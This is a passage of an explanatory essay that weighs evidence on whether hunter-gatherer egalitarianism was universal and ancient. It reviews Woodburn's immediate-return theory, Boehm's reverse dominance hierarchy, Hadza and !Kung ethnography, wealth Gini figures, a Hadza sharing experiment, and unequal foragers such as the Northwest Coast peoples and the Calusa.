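# How universal and ancient forager egalitarianism really was

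## The claim that early humans lived as equals

Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, are people who live mainly on wild plants, game and fish. Before farming began, roughly 10,000 years ago, everyone lived this way, and many anthropologists think they lived as equals. On this view, people moved from camp to camp in bands of a few dozen, owned little, had no chiefs, and joined forces against anyone who tried to take charge. The idea has spread beyond anthropology. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, found it in research on childcare, storytelling, property, warfare and the state, and say they have relied on it themselves. Some arguments about how AI systems will behave, or how people should arrange them, also draw on it.

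The claim is about the Pleistocene, the long epoch of ice ages, and especially its last part, the Late Pleistocene. No written records exist from that time. The Pleistocene was followed by the Holocene, the warm and fairly stable period that continues today. In the usual account, farming, chiefs and states all began in the Holocene.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2.6 million years ago | The Pleistocene begins |
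| About 129,000 years ago | The Late Pleistocene begins; anatomically modern humans already exist |
| About 11,700 years ago | The Holocene begins |
| About 10,000 years ago | People start to domesticate plants and animals |
| About 5,000 years ago | Growing numbers of people live in chiefdoms, under hereditary leaders |

The best-known descriptions of forager life date from the twentieth century. The Kalahari camps of the 1960s existed more than eleven thousand years after the Pleistocene ended, so any account of how Ice Age people governed themselves must be inferred from recent foragers, archaeology or the behaviour of other apes.

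### The 1966 symposium

The idea that early society had neither rich people nor rulers is older than the fieldwork. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote of a "primitive communism" (Laws 2022, *Egalitarianism*), and they took much of it from Lewis Henry Morgan's writing on the Iroquois. The modern version goes back to a conference at the University of Chicago from 6 to 9 April 1966, where the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore brought together people who had recently lived among foragers, along with archaeologists and students of evolution. The proceedings appeared as Lee and DeVore's *Man the Hunter* (1968). Fieldworkers reported on the !Kung (or Ju/'hoansi) of the Kalahari, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo forest, several Australian peoples and the Inuit, among others.

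In their opening chapter, Lee and DeVore estimated that humans had spent over 99 per cent of their time on earth as hunter-gatherers. They assumed that hunter-gatherers live in small groups and move around a lot. According to Singh and Glowacki's summary of the chapter, Lee and DeVore concluded from these assumptions that foragers were egalitarian, defended no territory and stored no food. They also concluded that foragers had little violence, because people with no strong tie to a place can walk away from a quarrel.

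Several participants reported that foragers fed themselves well on two to four hours' work a day. This matters for equality because people who can count on tomorrow's food have less reason to store it, and when food is stored, some people can own more of it than others. But Asen Balikci described hardship among the Netsilik Inuit, and the fieldworker who studied the Birhor of India reported that they worked hard and often went hungry.

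The editors, Lee and DeVore, were more careful than many who later cited them. They pointed out that the classic cases came from unusually harsh places, and that most Inuit, Aboriginal Australians and relatives of the Kalahari peoples had lived on much better land before contact. They also noted the large non-farming societies of the Northwest coast of North America, and thought that some Palaeolithic hunters in France and European Russia might have lived on a similar scale. These cautions did not spread as far as the two assumptions did. According to *The Evolution of Equality* (2024), scholars in much of the work that followed reasoned that because strong egalitarianism is common among modern foragers, it must have been innate in early human ancestors and must have been the social setting in which humans evolved. That conclusion goes far beyond what a few dozen field studies can show.

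### Woodburn on how foragers stay equal

The symposium did not settle how people without laws or police stay equal when some hunt better, work harder or want more than others. James Woodburn, who had reported on the Hadza in Chicago, addressed this question in a lecture, "Egalitarian Societies" (1982), which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reprints at length. He began by dividing foraging economies into two kinds.

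In an immediate-return system, people eat food on the day they get it or over the next few days. They do not store food, and their tools, though well made, take little labour to replace. In a delayed-return system, people hold assets that yield a return over months or years: boats, nets, weirs, stored food, and wild plants or herds they have tended. Woodburn also counts men's rights to give their female relatives in marriage among these assets. Such assets commit people to one another. A farmer needs others to help with the crop and protect it until the harvest, and a forager with a fish weir needs much the same help. Woodburn thought these commitments lead to lasting dependence and authority.

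He then described six immediate-return societies, including the !Kung, the Hadza, the Mbuti and the Batek of Malaysia, which he said systematically eliminate differences in wealth, power and status. He left out relations between the sexes, which he had written about elsewhere, so "equality" in the lecture mostly means equality among adult men.

Part of the explanation is that people can leave. Among the !Kung, about 13 per cent of the population moved permanently to another camp each year, and another 35 per cent divided their time between two or three camps. A man who likes giving orders will struggle to keep followers who can leave so easily. But much of what Woodburn described is levelling, which is what group members do to stop one person gaining power, wealth or standing over the rest. It is most intense when a man kills a large animal, because he could use the kill to build a following.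 The !Kung expect a successful hunter to belittle his own kill, and they meet boasting with scorn. A Hadza hunter who comes back from shooting a large animal sits down quietly with the other men and lets them notice the blood on his arrow.

Hadza men also spend far more hours gambling than getting food, and they mainly bet metal-headed arrows. They also bet knives, beads, pipes and cloth, so nobody keeps a pile of these goods for long. A man cannot bet his hunting bow or his plain wooden arrows, so even a heavy loser can still feed and protect himself.

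Woodburn rejected the need to travel light as the explanation for the rules against accumulation, because the rules also cover beads, arrowheads and arrow poison, which weigh almost nothing. This is a good argument that convenience is not the only reason for the rules, at least in these societies.

Others have also applied Woodburn's claim more broadly than he did. He thought that immediate-return and delayed-return systems were both common among foragers, and that such thorough equality occurred only in the first. If he was right, we cannot infer that Ice Age people were equals just from the fact that they hunted and gathered. We would also have to know that they ate their food soon after getting it and owned little that lasted.

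### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist who studied wild chimpanzees as well as people, asked why a species with hierarchical relatives and a hierarchical present would have had a long egalitarian period in between. The African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, as do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, but mobile foragers appear to have none. A graph of hierarchy over time, from the ancestor that humans share with those apes to the first states, would be shaped like a U, with foragers at the bottom.

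Boehm answered in a 1993 paper (excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*) and at greater length in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He argues that humans never lost the urge to dominate, and that foragers suppress it in one another.

People would like to dominate others, but they care even more about not being dominated. Subordinate apes also resent bullies, and Boehm thought that an ancestral ape living 5 to 7 million years ago probably formed coalitions that reduced the power of its alphas. Humans can go further because they can talk. Through gossip, they learn that their neighbours share their resentment, and they turn it into a common moral standard that a leader should be generous and modest and should not boss people about.

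When someone breaks that standard, the others usually respond mildly at first, by criticising him or making fun of him. If he gives orders, they ignore them. If he persists, they may move away and leave him behind, drive him out of the group or, as a last resort, kill him. In one of the milder cases, described in Woodburn's lecture, Mbuti men who hunt exceptionally well sometimes resent having their opinions disregarded, and the camp promptly ridicules them if they try to impose those opinions.

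Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. He argued that domination persists in such a group, but the weaker majority combines to control the strong few. He held that the rank and file stay equal only as long as they keep suppressing ambitious people, who do not give up after one humiliation.

This departed from the standard explanation. Morton Fried and others had argued that circumstances level people whatever they intend, because small groups that move often cannot pile up wealth and scattered food is hard for anyone to control. Boehm accepted that such pressures could be powerful, but objected that they differ from one way of life to another, while egalitarian politics is found among foragers, gardeners and herders alike. As far as he could see, the main things these peoples had in common were small local groups and a belief in equality, so he looked for a cause in their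 deliberate actions.

To test the idea, Boehm surveyed published ethnographies of small, self-governing communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, whether or not they were foragers. He looked for the specific ways in which followers restrained leaders or other assertive men, and he counted only deliberate acts. He therefore excluded the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people as sorcerers. The victims were people whom others saw as unusually aggressive, so the killings looked like levelling, but Bruce Knauft, who had studied the Gebusi, believed that they did not consciously single out the aggressive. Boehm's evidence on executions elsewhere includes cases from the !Kung, the Inuit and Aboriginal Australians.

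The survey shows that deliberate levelling occurs on several continents and in quite different economies. But as Boehm himself acknowledged, the project necessarily rested on "slim ethnographic evidence". Most ethnographers had not set out to study how followers control leaders. A report that a community once killed a bully shows that this could happen there, but it is little evidence of how often it did or how many bullies got their way. The evidence, like Woodburn's, is also mainly about men.

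*Current Anthropology* published the paper with comments from other scholars, and the idea that these societies were hierarchies of any sort met resistance. The more familiar view was that foragers are simply equals. Boehm replied that this impression is misleading because subordinates control the situation so firmly that an observer sees no struggle, an argument he developed in later work. He maintained that humans are as prone to rivalry over status as the other African apes. The ridicule and the expulsions support his view, since people who never tried to dominate one another would have little use for them.

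### Rough parity

Boehm's mechanism works only if the group can win, and Woodburn explained why it usually could. Among the !Kung, Hadza, Mbuti and Batek, every man has access to hunting weapons, which kill people as readily as game. The Hadza know that an enemy could shoot them while they sleep in camp or ambush them while they hunt alone, and that they have no effective protection against an ambush. Boehm added that a leader in such a society has no bodyguards or loyal police to protect him from the rest of the group.

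Rough parity is the condition in which no individual is so strong that a few others could not stop or kill him. It concerns power, and can exist alongside considerable inequality in other things. In a camp of ten men, one brilliant hunter might bring in half the meat, own more beads and arrows than anybody else, and be listened to the most. The camp would be unequal in wealth and standing, but it would still have rough parity if the hunter slept in the open like the others, all of whom had poisoned arrows, and any two of them could kill him in the night. If instead all ten men owned exactly the same things, but five of them served as armed guards for a sixth and did whatever he told them, the camp would lack rough parity despite its equal wealth.

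The first camp is close to real ones. Among the Hadza and !Kung, a small proportion of the men kill a high proportion of the animals. The levelling that Woodburn described keeps a skilled hunter from becoming rich or powerful. Rough parity makes such levelling possible, but people who could stop a man from leading may still prefer to follow him because he finds food or settles their quarrels.

### The nomadic-egalitarian model

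By the end of the century these strands had merged into a general picture of human life before the Holocene. Singh and Glowacki, who reject it, call it the nomadic-egalitarian model and set out five features, which are supposed to have held for tens of thousands of years and possibly much longer:

1. People lived in bands of up to several dozen, within wider groups of hundreds or a few thousand who shared a language and culture.
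2. Bands moved often and changed their membership. People stored very little, relied on sharing to get through bad times, and had only weak notions of property.
3. People of similar age and sex were roughly equal, both because wealth differed little and because gossip, teasing and joint violence kept would-be dominators down.
4. People cooperated mostly with members of their own band, and large-scale collective action did not occur.
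5. Nobody farmed, whether by growing crops or by managing animals.

The third feature is the one at issue here, and it runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One question is whether equal bands were nearly universal among foragers or just one common arrangement among several. Evidence from recent foragers can partly settle this, provided researchers look at all of them, not only the !Kung and the Hadza, and measure how equal even those two peoples are.

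Boehm wrote that humans were basically egalitarian before twelve thousand years ago, and had been for thousands of generations. He took this claim from Knauft and described it as a "major assumption". Even if equality was very common among foragers of the last few centuries, it could still be recent, because contact with farmers and states may have broken up older forms of authority. Determining whether it is ancient requires either evidence from the Pleistocene or a good argument that recent foragers resemble Pleistocene ones.

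The remaining claim is that levelling produced the equality. In a small band that moves every few weeks and owns almost nothing, Fried's automatic pressures and Boehm's deliberate ones lead to the same outcome, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. If people are equal because they insist on it, some of them should stay equal after they settle down or begin to store food, but if mobility and poverty were responsible, chiefs should appear fairly soon after there is something worth controlling. Laws notes that some anthropologists stress the particular, often harsh conditions under which egalitarian foragers have lived, while others stress how resilient their levelling habits are when those conditions change.

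## What "egalitarian" means and how equal foragers are

A camp can be equal in one respect and unequal in another, and anthropologists use the word "egalitarian" for at least four different things:

1. Equal outcomes: people end up with much the same food, goods, standing and number of children.
2. Equal access to resources: everyone may use the land, water, materials and knowledge that a living requires.
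3. Freedom from command: no adult can make another obey.
4. A preference for equality: people want others to have as much as they do, even when an unequal division would suit them better.

Any of these can exist without the others. People with the same right to a forest will collect different amounts of honey. A tyrant could give everyone identical rations. People who each want more than their share may still end up with equal shares if they stop one another from taking more. Laws, in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, combines two of the senses and describes an egalitarian society as one that appears to value both personal autonomy and material equality. *The Evolution of Equality* places societies on a scale from weak to strong egalitarianism, and the weak form requires only the absence of real political hierarchy.

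Much of the confusion about forager equality comes from observing one kind of equality and inferring another. For example, a fieldworker can watch a camp divide a carcass evenly but cannot see whether they care about fairness.

### Land, food and authority among the Hadza and the !Kung

The Hadza and the !Kung come closest to fully equal access to resources. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, compared ethnographies of African foragers, most of them from fieldwork between 1950 and 1985. In these accounts, people make what they need from materials that anyone may gather, and children learn by copying adults, so nobody has to pay for training or inherit equipment. Each !Kung waterhole and the land around it has a core group of "owners", but they let other members and visitors use it too, and Thomson and colleagues regard the ownership as mostly symbolic. Access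 also depends on sex, since men do most of the hunting and women most of the gathering.

The evidence for freedom from command is also good. Each local group of !Kung has a central figure who inherits the position through the male line, but he has no authority over the others and no extra wealth. The !Kung use their word for "chief" to make fun of people. The Hadza sometimes name a camp after an older man, which may be a sign of respect but gives him no role. Woodburn thought that the Hadza had no procedure for reaching joint decisions. Some people still have more influence, because campmates seek advice from those with experience, skill in hunting or speaking, and a reputation for modesty, but anyone who dislikes the advice can ignore it.

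Outcomes are less equal. A large animal feeds the whole camp, but plant foods and small game mostly stay within the household. Among the Hadza, only initiated men may eat certain choice cuts, known as *epeme* meat, although everyone normally gets some part of the animal. Many !Kung belong to a network of gift exchange called *hxaro*, in which partners pass on possessions they are not using, so nobody has many more goods than anyone else for long. But some people have more partners than others, and the !Kung whom Lee described as wealthy were those with the most partners.

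### How four African peoples hold one another level

Thomson and colleagues first looked at foragers worldwide, searching a large database of ethnographies for passages about status and social stratification. They found 1,280 paragraphs on 73 foraging cultures. In the first 400 they coded, descriptions of hierarchy outnumbered descriptions of equality. They warned that these search terms may not give a balanced picture, which is reasonable, because ethnographers have little to write about social classes where none exist. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that nearly all foragers live as equals.

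They then concentrated on Africa, whose foragers have the strongest reputation for equality, and read 666 paragraphs about four peoples. Three have immediate-return economies: the Hadza, the Mbuti, and the San, southern African peoples who include the !Kung. The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania, who traditionally lived by hunting, gathering and trading honey, are closer to Woodburn's delayed-return type. The four peoples probably share no recent ancestry, so they probably did not all inherit their customs from one source. The researchers dropped 123 paragraphs that mentioned none of the mechanisms they were studying, then counted how many of the rest mentioned each mechanism.

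| Share of paragraphs that mention | Hadza | Mbuti | San | Okiek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between camps | 48% | 24% | 30% | 5% |
| Open access to resources and roles | 21% | 29% | 41% | 26% |
| Sharing and transfers | 30% | 24% | 36% | 19% |
| Informal, non-coercive leadership | 58% | 28% | 53% | 72% |
| Joint decisions and settling disputes | 48% | 46% | 31% | 47% |
| Enforcing social norms | 48% | 72% | 45% | 30% |
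| Number of paragraphs | 33 | 160 | 307 | 43 |

The percentages show what ethnographers wrote about, which is only a rough guide to what people did. The Hadza column is based on 33 paragraphs, and all the Mbuti material comes from five documents, so a single writer's interests could account for much of it. The descriptions behind the numbers are more informative. In all three immediate-return groups, people united by shared moral standards formed coalitions to put down anyone who behaved like a superior, as Boehm's theory requires. All four groups occasionally exiled disruptive people. One Mbuti camp blamed a series of deaths on a witch and chose to expel the suspect rather than beat or kill them.

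Whether the Okiek were egalitarian depends on the sense of the word, because they lacked chiefs but did not have equal access to resources. Their lineages owned the rights to certain products of the land and decided who could live there, and beehives and livestock passed down the male line. They also used fewer levelling mechanisms than the other three peoples.

The ethnographies also offer evidence on whether levelling or mobility keeps people equal. When some !Kung settled down in the twentieth century, they came to rely on stored food, competed for territory and shared within a narrower circle. Centralised leadership and differences in wealth followed. For these !Kung at least, a tradition of levelling was not enough once they stopped moving. One people's experience is not conclusive, particularly since these !Kung settled among herders, farmers and officials.

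Thomson and colleagues chose these peoples partly because theories of egalitarian society were based on them. Their study can therefore show how such societies work, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

### Seven kinds of inequality

Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist who works with the Hadza, and Chris von Rueden, who studies leadership, also wrote *Fiercely Egalitarian* with two others. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (2025), they argue that no human society is equal in every area of life, and they review seven domains in which supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal. The middle column of the table gives their evidence as The Debrief summarises it in *New Study Debunks the Myth of Truly "Egalitarian" Societies in Human History*, and the last column adds a Hadza or !Kung example.

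| Domain | Inequality in societies with a reputation for equality | Hadza or !Kung example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied capital (strength, health, skill) | Strong men and good hunters often have more influence and better marriage prospects; some groups abandoned the infirm | A few men make most of the kills |
| Social capital | People with more kin and allies get more help in quarrels, illness and hunger | Some !Kung have many more gift partners than others |
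| Leadership | Some people regularly have more say in group decisions | Campmates seek out respected people for advice |
| Gender | Men and women differ in work, ritual authority and exposure to violence | Hadza women may not eat *epeme* meat |
| Age and knowledge | Older men control secret knowledge and influence marriages | Hadza males may not eat *epeme* meat before initiation |
| Material wealth and land | Some groups hold exclusive rights to land, trees or stretches of coast | A core group of !Kung "owns" each waterhole |
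| Reproduction | Older or higher-status men may have several wives | Hadza men with a better name as hunters have younger wives |

The general evidence comes from many societies, so it does not show that any one of them is seriously unequal in all seven ways. It is also easy to show that perfect equality does not exist, and neither Woodburn nor Boehm had claimed equality in every area of life. It matters more how large the inequalities are and whether they give some people power over others.

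The evidence on leadership is broader. *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (Garfield, Syme and Hagen, 2020) coded 1,212 ethnographic texts about leaders in 59 mostly non-industrial societies. It found that hunter-gatherers tended to lack leaders with coercive authority, which fits the Hadza and !Kung accounts. But the texts also suggested that leaders nearly everywhere receive material and social benefits. Leaders who cannot coerce anyone may still gain from leading, perhaps because followers reward them for settling disputes or organising joint work.

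Men with high status also tend to have more children. Garfield and colleagues report that a 2016 comparison of non-industrial societies by von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi found a positive link between men's status and most measures of their reproductive success, whatever the society lived on. The link is harder to see in the most egalitarian groups. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that it is less clear among the Hadza than in many other small-scale societies. Among the Batek of Malaysia, neither a person's success in finding food nor their willingness to share it predicts how many children they have. Still, well-regarded Hadza hunters have younger wives, who have more childbearing years ahead of them, so levelling may weaken the reproductive advantage of high status without abolishing it.

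### Measuring differences in wealth

Economists often use the Gini coefficient to compare inequality between societies. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. One way to calculate it is to add up the differences in wealth between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people multiplied by their total wealth.

Suppose four men own one, two, three and four arrows. There are six pairs of men, and the differences between them are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 10. Dividing that by the number of men times the total number of arrows (4 × 10) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If one man had seven arrows and the others had one each, the differences would add up to 18 and the coefficient would be 0.45.

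Those two camps are close to the real range. Eric Alden Smith and colleagues, in *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers* (2010), studied five foraging populations, including the Hadza and the !Kung, and found an average Gini coefficient of about 0.25. The wider research project found about 0.27 for small-scale gardeners, 0.42 for herders and 0.48 for more intensive farmers. On this measure foragers are much more equal than herders and intensive farmers but hardly more equal than gardeners, which counts against any account in which human equality ended when people first planted crops.

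Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) describe the three types of wealth that such research uses: material wealth, such as food or territory; relational wealth, meaning social networks; and embodied wealth, such as knowledge and skill. The averages weight each type by its importance in the society's economy. This probably lowers the figure for foragers, who depend heavily on their own bodies and skills. Hunters differ much less in strength than herders do in cattle, since one herder can own fifty times as many as his neighbour.

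Inheritance also matters, because differences in wealth grow when parents can pass them on. Thomson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and others that found foragers pass on relatively little wealth to their children, especially material wealth.

### Whether the Hadza prefer equal shares

In economic games, people from hunter-gatherer societies are often more selfish than Americans or Europeans, according to Stibbard-Hawkes in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026). Hadza food sharing may therefore not be evidence of a deep preference for equality, since people with that preference should also share when nobody is watching. The finding also does not fit a similar prediction in *Better to Receive Than to Give* by Frank Marlowe, an anthropologist who ran earlier experiments with the Hadza. He reasoned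 that if food sharing rests on people rewarding cooperators and punishing cheats, hunter-gatherers in these games should split the stakes equally and punish those who do not.

One explanation is that the games were unrealistic. Most allowed people only to give, while Hadza in camp also ask for food and take it. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, therefore designed a game that allowed both giving and taking. They ran it with 117 Hadza adults in 2019 and published the final paper in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

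Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*. Each participant met a researcher in private, away from the main camp, and saw a photograph of themselves beside a face-down photograph of a real campmate, whose identity they did not know. A coin flip decided whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. The participant could then give the campmate tokens, take some, or leave the split unchanged, and the campmate had no say. Participants received a dried banana chip, a prized food, for each token they ended up with.

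Of those who started with eight tokens, 40.9 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took more. Of those who started with four, 58.8 per cent took tokens, often more than the two they needed for an equal split. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that the most common choice in both conditions was to take everything, which people did more than 21 per cent of the time. The published percentages are consistent with 66 people starting ahead and 51 starting behind, which would mean that about nine of the 51 gave tokens to someone who already had more.

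The starting point made a large difference, even though everyone in the game could choose any division of twelve tokens between two people. Someone who cared only about an equal division would have chosen six each from either starting point. The overall results resembled real Hadza sharing only when people began with fewer tokens.

This is partly because someone who starts with eight tokens has to give up two to reach six each, and most people would not give up any. Someone who starts with four has to take two, which is in their own interest. Some people took more than two, while others took nothing or gave some away, and presumably these choices partly offset one another. An even average therefore does not mean that most people chose an even split.

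In a real camp, people with less food soon demand a share from anyone who has a lot, a practice anthropologists call demand sharing. The person who demands food one week may be the one with plenty the next. If everyone makes such demands, food ends up fairly evenly spread, even though each person is looking after their own interests.

The game has limits. It removed the public scrutiny that normally surrounds food, so it tests what people want in private rather than how they behave in company. Taking was also easier than in camp, where a person who takes too much has to face the owner. People may also treat dried banana chips differently from fresh meat. Stibbard-Hawkes says the Hadza have quite different ideas about what they should share when he asks about cash or grain. Smith and colleagues allow that shared norms of fairness, enforced from outside, could sustain equal shares even if few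 people privately prefer them.

Foragers also differ among themselves. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, a 2016 study of the Agta of the Philippines, used games of giving and taking among campmates. In the giving game, players kept 68 per cent of the stake on average in three camps where people regularly returned one another's gifts of food, and about 91 per cent in three camps without such exchanges. In the taking game, players took 67 per cent in the first set of camps and 88 per cent in the second. Since camps of the same people can differ this much, a result from the Hadza is not evidence of a single attitude to sharing among all foragers, or among all humans.

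Hadza with more experience of schooling, wage labour and national Swahili culture were somewhat less likely to correct a division that put them at a disadvantage. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Kristopher Smith, the lead author, pointed out the irony that more inequality remains when people who have less will not take from those who have more.

### Defining egalitarian societies by what people can secure

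If equal outcomes are rare and a preference for equality is doubtful, "egalitarian" may need a different definition. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose calling a society egalitarian when its social and natural circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources. They name six processes that keep such societies relatively equal.

Two of them concern food. In demand sharing, people with less food get some from people with more. In risk-pooling, hunters with uncertain luck feed one another, so that nobody goes hungry after a bad week. Two concern status. People lower the status of anyone who boasts, and they also compete to seem generous, because a good reputation brings help later. The last two protect autonomy. Groups make decisions by consensus, and people who dislike a decision or a neighbour can move to another camp.

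On this account, life among equals can be quarrelsome because people want more than their share and equality doesn't come easily. Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan that hunter-gatherer egalitarianism is often stressful and involves plenty of complaining. In *Nightmare egalitarianism*, Buitron, Mühlfried and Steinmüller (2026) go further and connect the effort to make people equal with envy, mistrust and violence.

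However, the definition sets a minimum for most people but no maximum for anyone. A society with very rich families could therefore qualify if nearly everyone else had enough food, respect and independence, while a camp of equally hungry people might not. "Most" is also vague, and status is hard to measure on a common scale. The definition works well as a description of how the Hadza stay fairly equal, but it needs more precise thresholds to be used for classifying societies.

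Meliou and Ramoglou (2026), in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary for the same journal, accept the new approach but object that the six processes do not serve everyone equally well. People can escape a bully by moving away, but a woman with small children and few relatives elsewhere may be unable to. Everyone may speak when a camp seeks consensus, but age, sex, kinship and reputation affect who is listened to. Demanding a share works better for people with allies. The commentary offers no new data on foragers, so the size of the problem remains open, but fieldworkers could measure it, for example by recording who leaves a camp after a quarrel.

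The blog post *Are Humans Egalitarian?* goes further, concluding that humans have no general moral norm of equality. It argues that people take part in these processes for reasons other than reducing inequality, that each process reduces only some inequalities, and that societies vary in which ones they use. The first two of these points seem right, but the conclusion is too strong. People may share a norm against hoarding meat, and enforce it on one another, even if each would privately like to keep the meat. The Hadza experiment does not rule this out.

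Stibbard-Hawkes himself rejects the headline that egalitarianism is a myth. He told Dolan that hunter-gatherers are, relatively speaking, very egalitarian, but that it is a mistake to attribute this to unusual generosity. The wealth figures support the first claim, at least compared with herders and intensive farmers.

### Equality among men

Research on leadership is mostly about men, as is Woodburn's and Boehm's evidence. Of the texts that Garfield and colleagues coded, 88.1 per cent discussed male leaders and 2.5 per cent discussed female ones. They note that in some studies sex only weakly predicts community leadership after controlling for factors such as education and social network size. Differences in these factors help explain the gap between men and women in leadership, but women with smaller networks still have less influence.

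A society can arguably be called "egalitarian" even if only its men are equal. Most men under a chief or a king also have to obey someone, so a society in which no man commands another is politically unusual, whatever the position of its women. Boehm's theory requires only this equality among men, provided that the people most likely to seize power are men and that other men can stop them.

But men who treat one another as equals may still jointly control women and the young. Where men have the right to give their female relatives in marriage, equality among men may even depend on this control, because the men have agreed on how to distribute wives. Saying that people in such a society lived as equals would be misleading, and "equality among men" is more accurate.

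Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's definition leads to the same answer. Adult men are a minority in any ordinary camp, so a society in which only they could secure food, respect and independence would deny these things to most people. The Hadza and the !Kung may well meet the definition, since women in many forager societies have considerable freedom over where they live, whom they marry and how they find food.

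## Foragers with chiefs, inherited rank and slaves

The Hadza and the !Kung represent only one kind of forager society. On the Pacific coast from Alaska to Washington State, among peoples who grew no food, people were born nobles, commoners or slaves. In southern Florida, a hereditary ruler collected tribute from dozens of fishing villages. Anthropologists call such peoples complex hunter-gatherers. They have some combination of settled villages, large groups, inherited rank, stored wealth and slaves. Many still move with the seasons, but less than the !Kung do. Some of their villages have held more than a thousand people.

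### The Pacific Northwest Coast

The peoples of the Northwest Coast, including the Tlingit and the Haida, depended above all on salmon. It provided half the diet or more in most of these societies, according to *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli 2022), which reviews accounts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The fish come in huge numbers, but each run lasts only a month or two, and people caught them mainly at the mouths of streams. Catching enough fish was easier than processing them all before they spoiled, so anyone who held a good site needed many workers.

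People lived in house groups of a few dozen to several hundred. They spent at least half the year together in a winter village, often in a single cedar-plank longhouse, and split into smaller parties in the warmer months. The senior man of the leading family was the house chief. He and his close kin held title to particular fishing sites, and nearly all these societies passed each site to a specific heir, usually the next chief. Nobles also owned crests, songs and ceremonies, and said that a spirit had granted these rights to a remote ancestor.

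Commoners, many of them more distant relatives of the chief, worked under his direction. He controlled much of what the group produced and took a share even of what people caught on their own. These goods supported feasts, raiding parties and the artists who carved masks and totem poles. In hard times, the nobles fared much better than everyone else. But a chief had to justify his position by managing the work well and keeping up alliances. If he demanded too much of commoners, they could move to any other group where they had relatives.

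Slaves could not leave. Most were men, women and children captured in raids on other villages, and others were born into slavery. Only nobles owned slaves, and they had complete power over their slaves' labour and lives.

The number of slaves is uncertain. Donald (2023), in *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America*, first published in 1997, argues that slaves were central to these societies. According to *The mismeasure of human history*, he concluded that perhaps a quarter of the population lived in bondage. Estimates for particular peoples and villages range from about a fifth to two-fifths. Smith and colleagues describe each local group as having a few slaves, who mostly did drudge work. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a quarter of a house group of forty is only ten people, but they differ on how much the economy depended on slaves.

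All these figures come from a period when the European fur trade was already changing slavery on the coast. Ames (2001), in *Slaves, Chiefs and Labour on the Northern Northwest Coast*, traces the development of an elite on the northern coast back at least 3,000 years, but reports that slavery is much harder to detect archaeologically. The scale of slavery before European contact therefore remains uncertain.

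### The Calusa of Florida

The Calusa had a much larger political system. Singh and Glowacki write that Spaniards who recorded Calusa life in the mid-1500s found 50 to 60 villages on Florida's southwest coast under one government. Its domain stretched from Tampa to Cape Canaveral and south to the Florida Keys, an area larger than Switzerland. The ruler inherited his position, held it for life and collected tribute. The Calusa also supported full-time religious and military specialists and built large public works.

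They planted some squash and papaya and tended chilli peppers, but these added very little to their food supply. Their surplus came from the rich coastal waters. Singh and Glowacki call their society a state or a large chiefdom. Under either description, a people who lived mainly by fishing and gathering had a central government.

Accounts of Calusa politics depend heavily on Spanish observers, who came from a monarchy and may have made the Calusa ruler sound more like their own king than he was. The public works show that the Calusa could organise a great deal of labour, but other foragers did this without a known ruler. More than 3,000 years ago, at Poverty Point in Louisiana, an estimated 2,000 labourers and 1,000 supporters built a huge earthen mound in less than three months. The Calusa's tribute and full-time soldiers are therefore better evidence of hierarchy than their building projects.

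### Cases from 34 regions

Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions and code them for four traits: reduced mobility, large groups, inequality and management of plants or animals. "Inequality" here means substantial differences in material wealth, formal ranks, coercive authority or some combination. All 34 cases have reduced mobility. Seventeen also have inequality, while thirteen have only reduced mobility.

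| Area | Cases | Inequality | Reduced mobility only | Large groups or resource management, but no inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Middle East | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Europe and the rest of Asia | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Oceania | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| North America | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| South America | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 17 | 13 | 4 |

Inequality among foragers therefore extends beyond one coast to Japan, Australia, New Guinea, Chile and Brazil, and these peoples can hardly all have copied it from one another. In fourteen of the seventeen unequal cases, people relied at least partly on fish, shellfish or other aquatic food. In the other three, people hunted mammoth, bison and horse on the Russian Plain, ate wild cereals and gazelle in the Middle East, or lived on wild relatives of the llama in the high Andes.

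The list is less useful for estimating how often settled foragers became unequal, because Singh and Glowacki gathered examples rather than drawing a random sample. Many of the cases are also known only from archaeology, so a society not coded as unequal may have had ranks that left no trace.

Small and mobile groups could also have coercive leaders. Singh and Glowacki cite reports of coercive authority near the Bering Strait and among the Khanti of western Siberia, whose shamans and elders reportedly treated poor people like slaves. In parts of Australia, older men jointly held ritual or political authority over everyone else.

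### Coordination, war and control of resources

Complex hunter-gatherers tend to live where food is dense, rich and predictable. Singh and Glowacki discuss three possible reasons why people in such places would accept unequal rank, which is less obvious than why they would stay.

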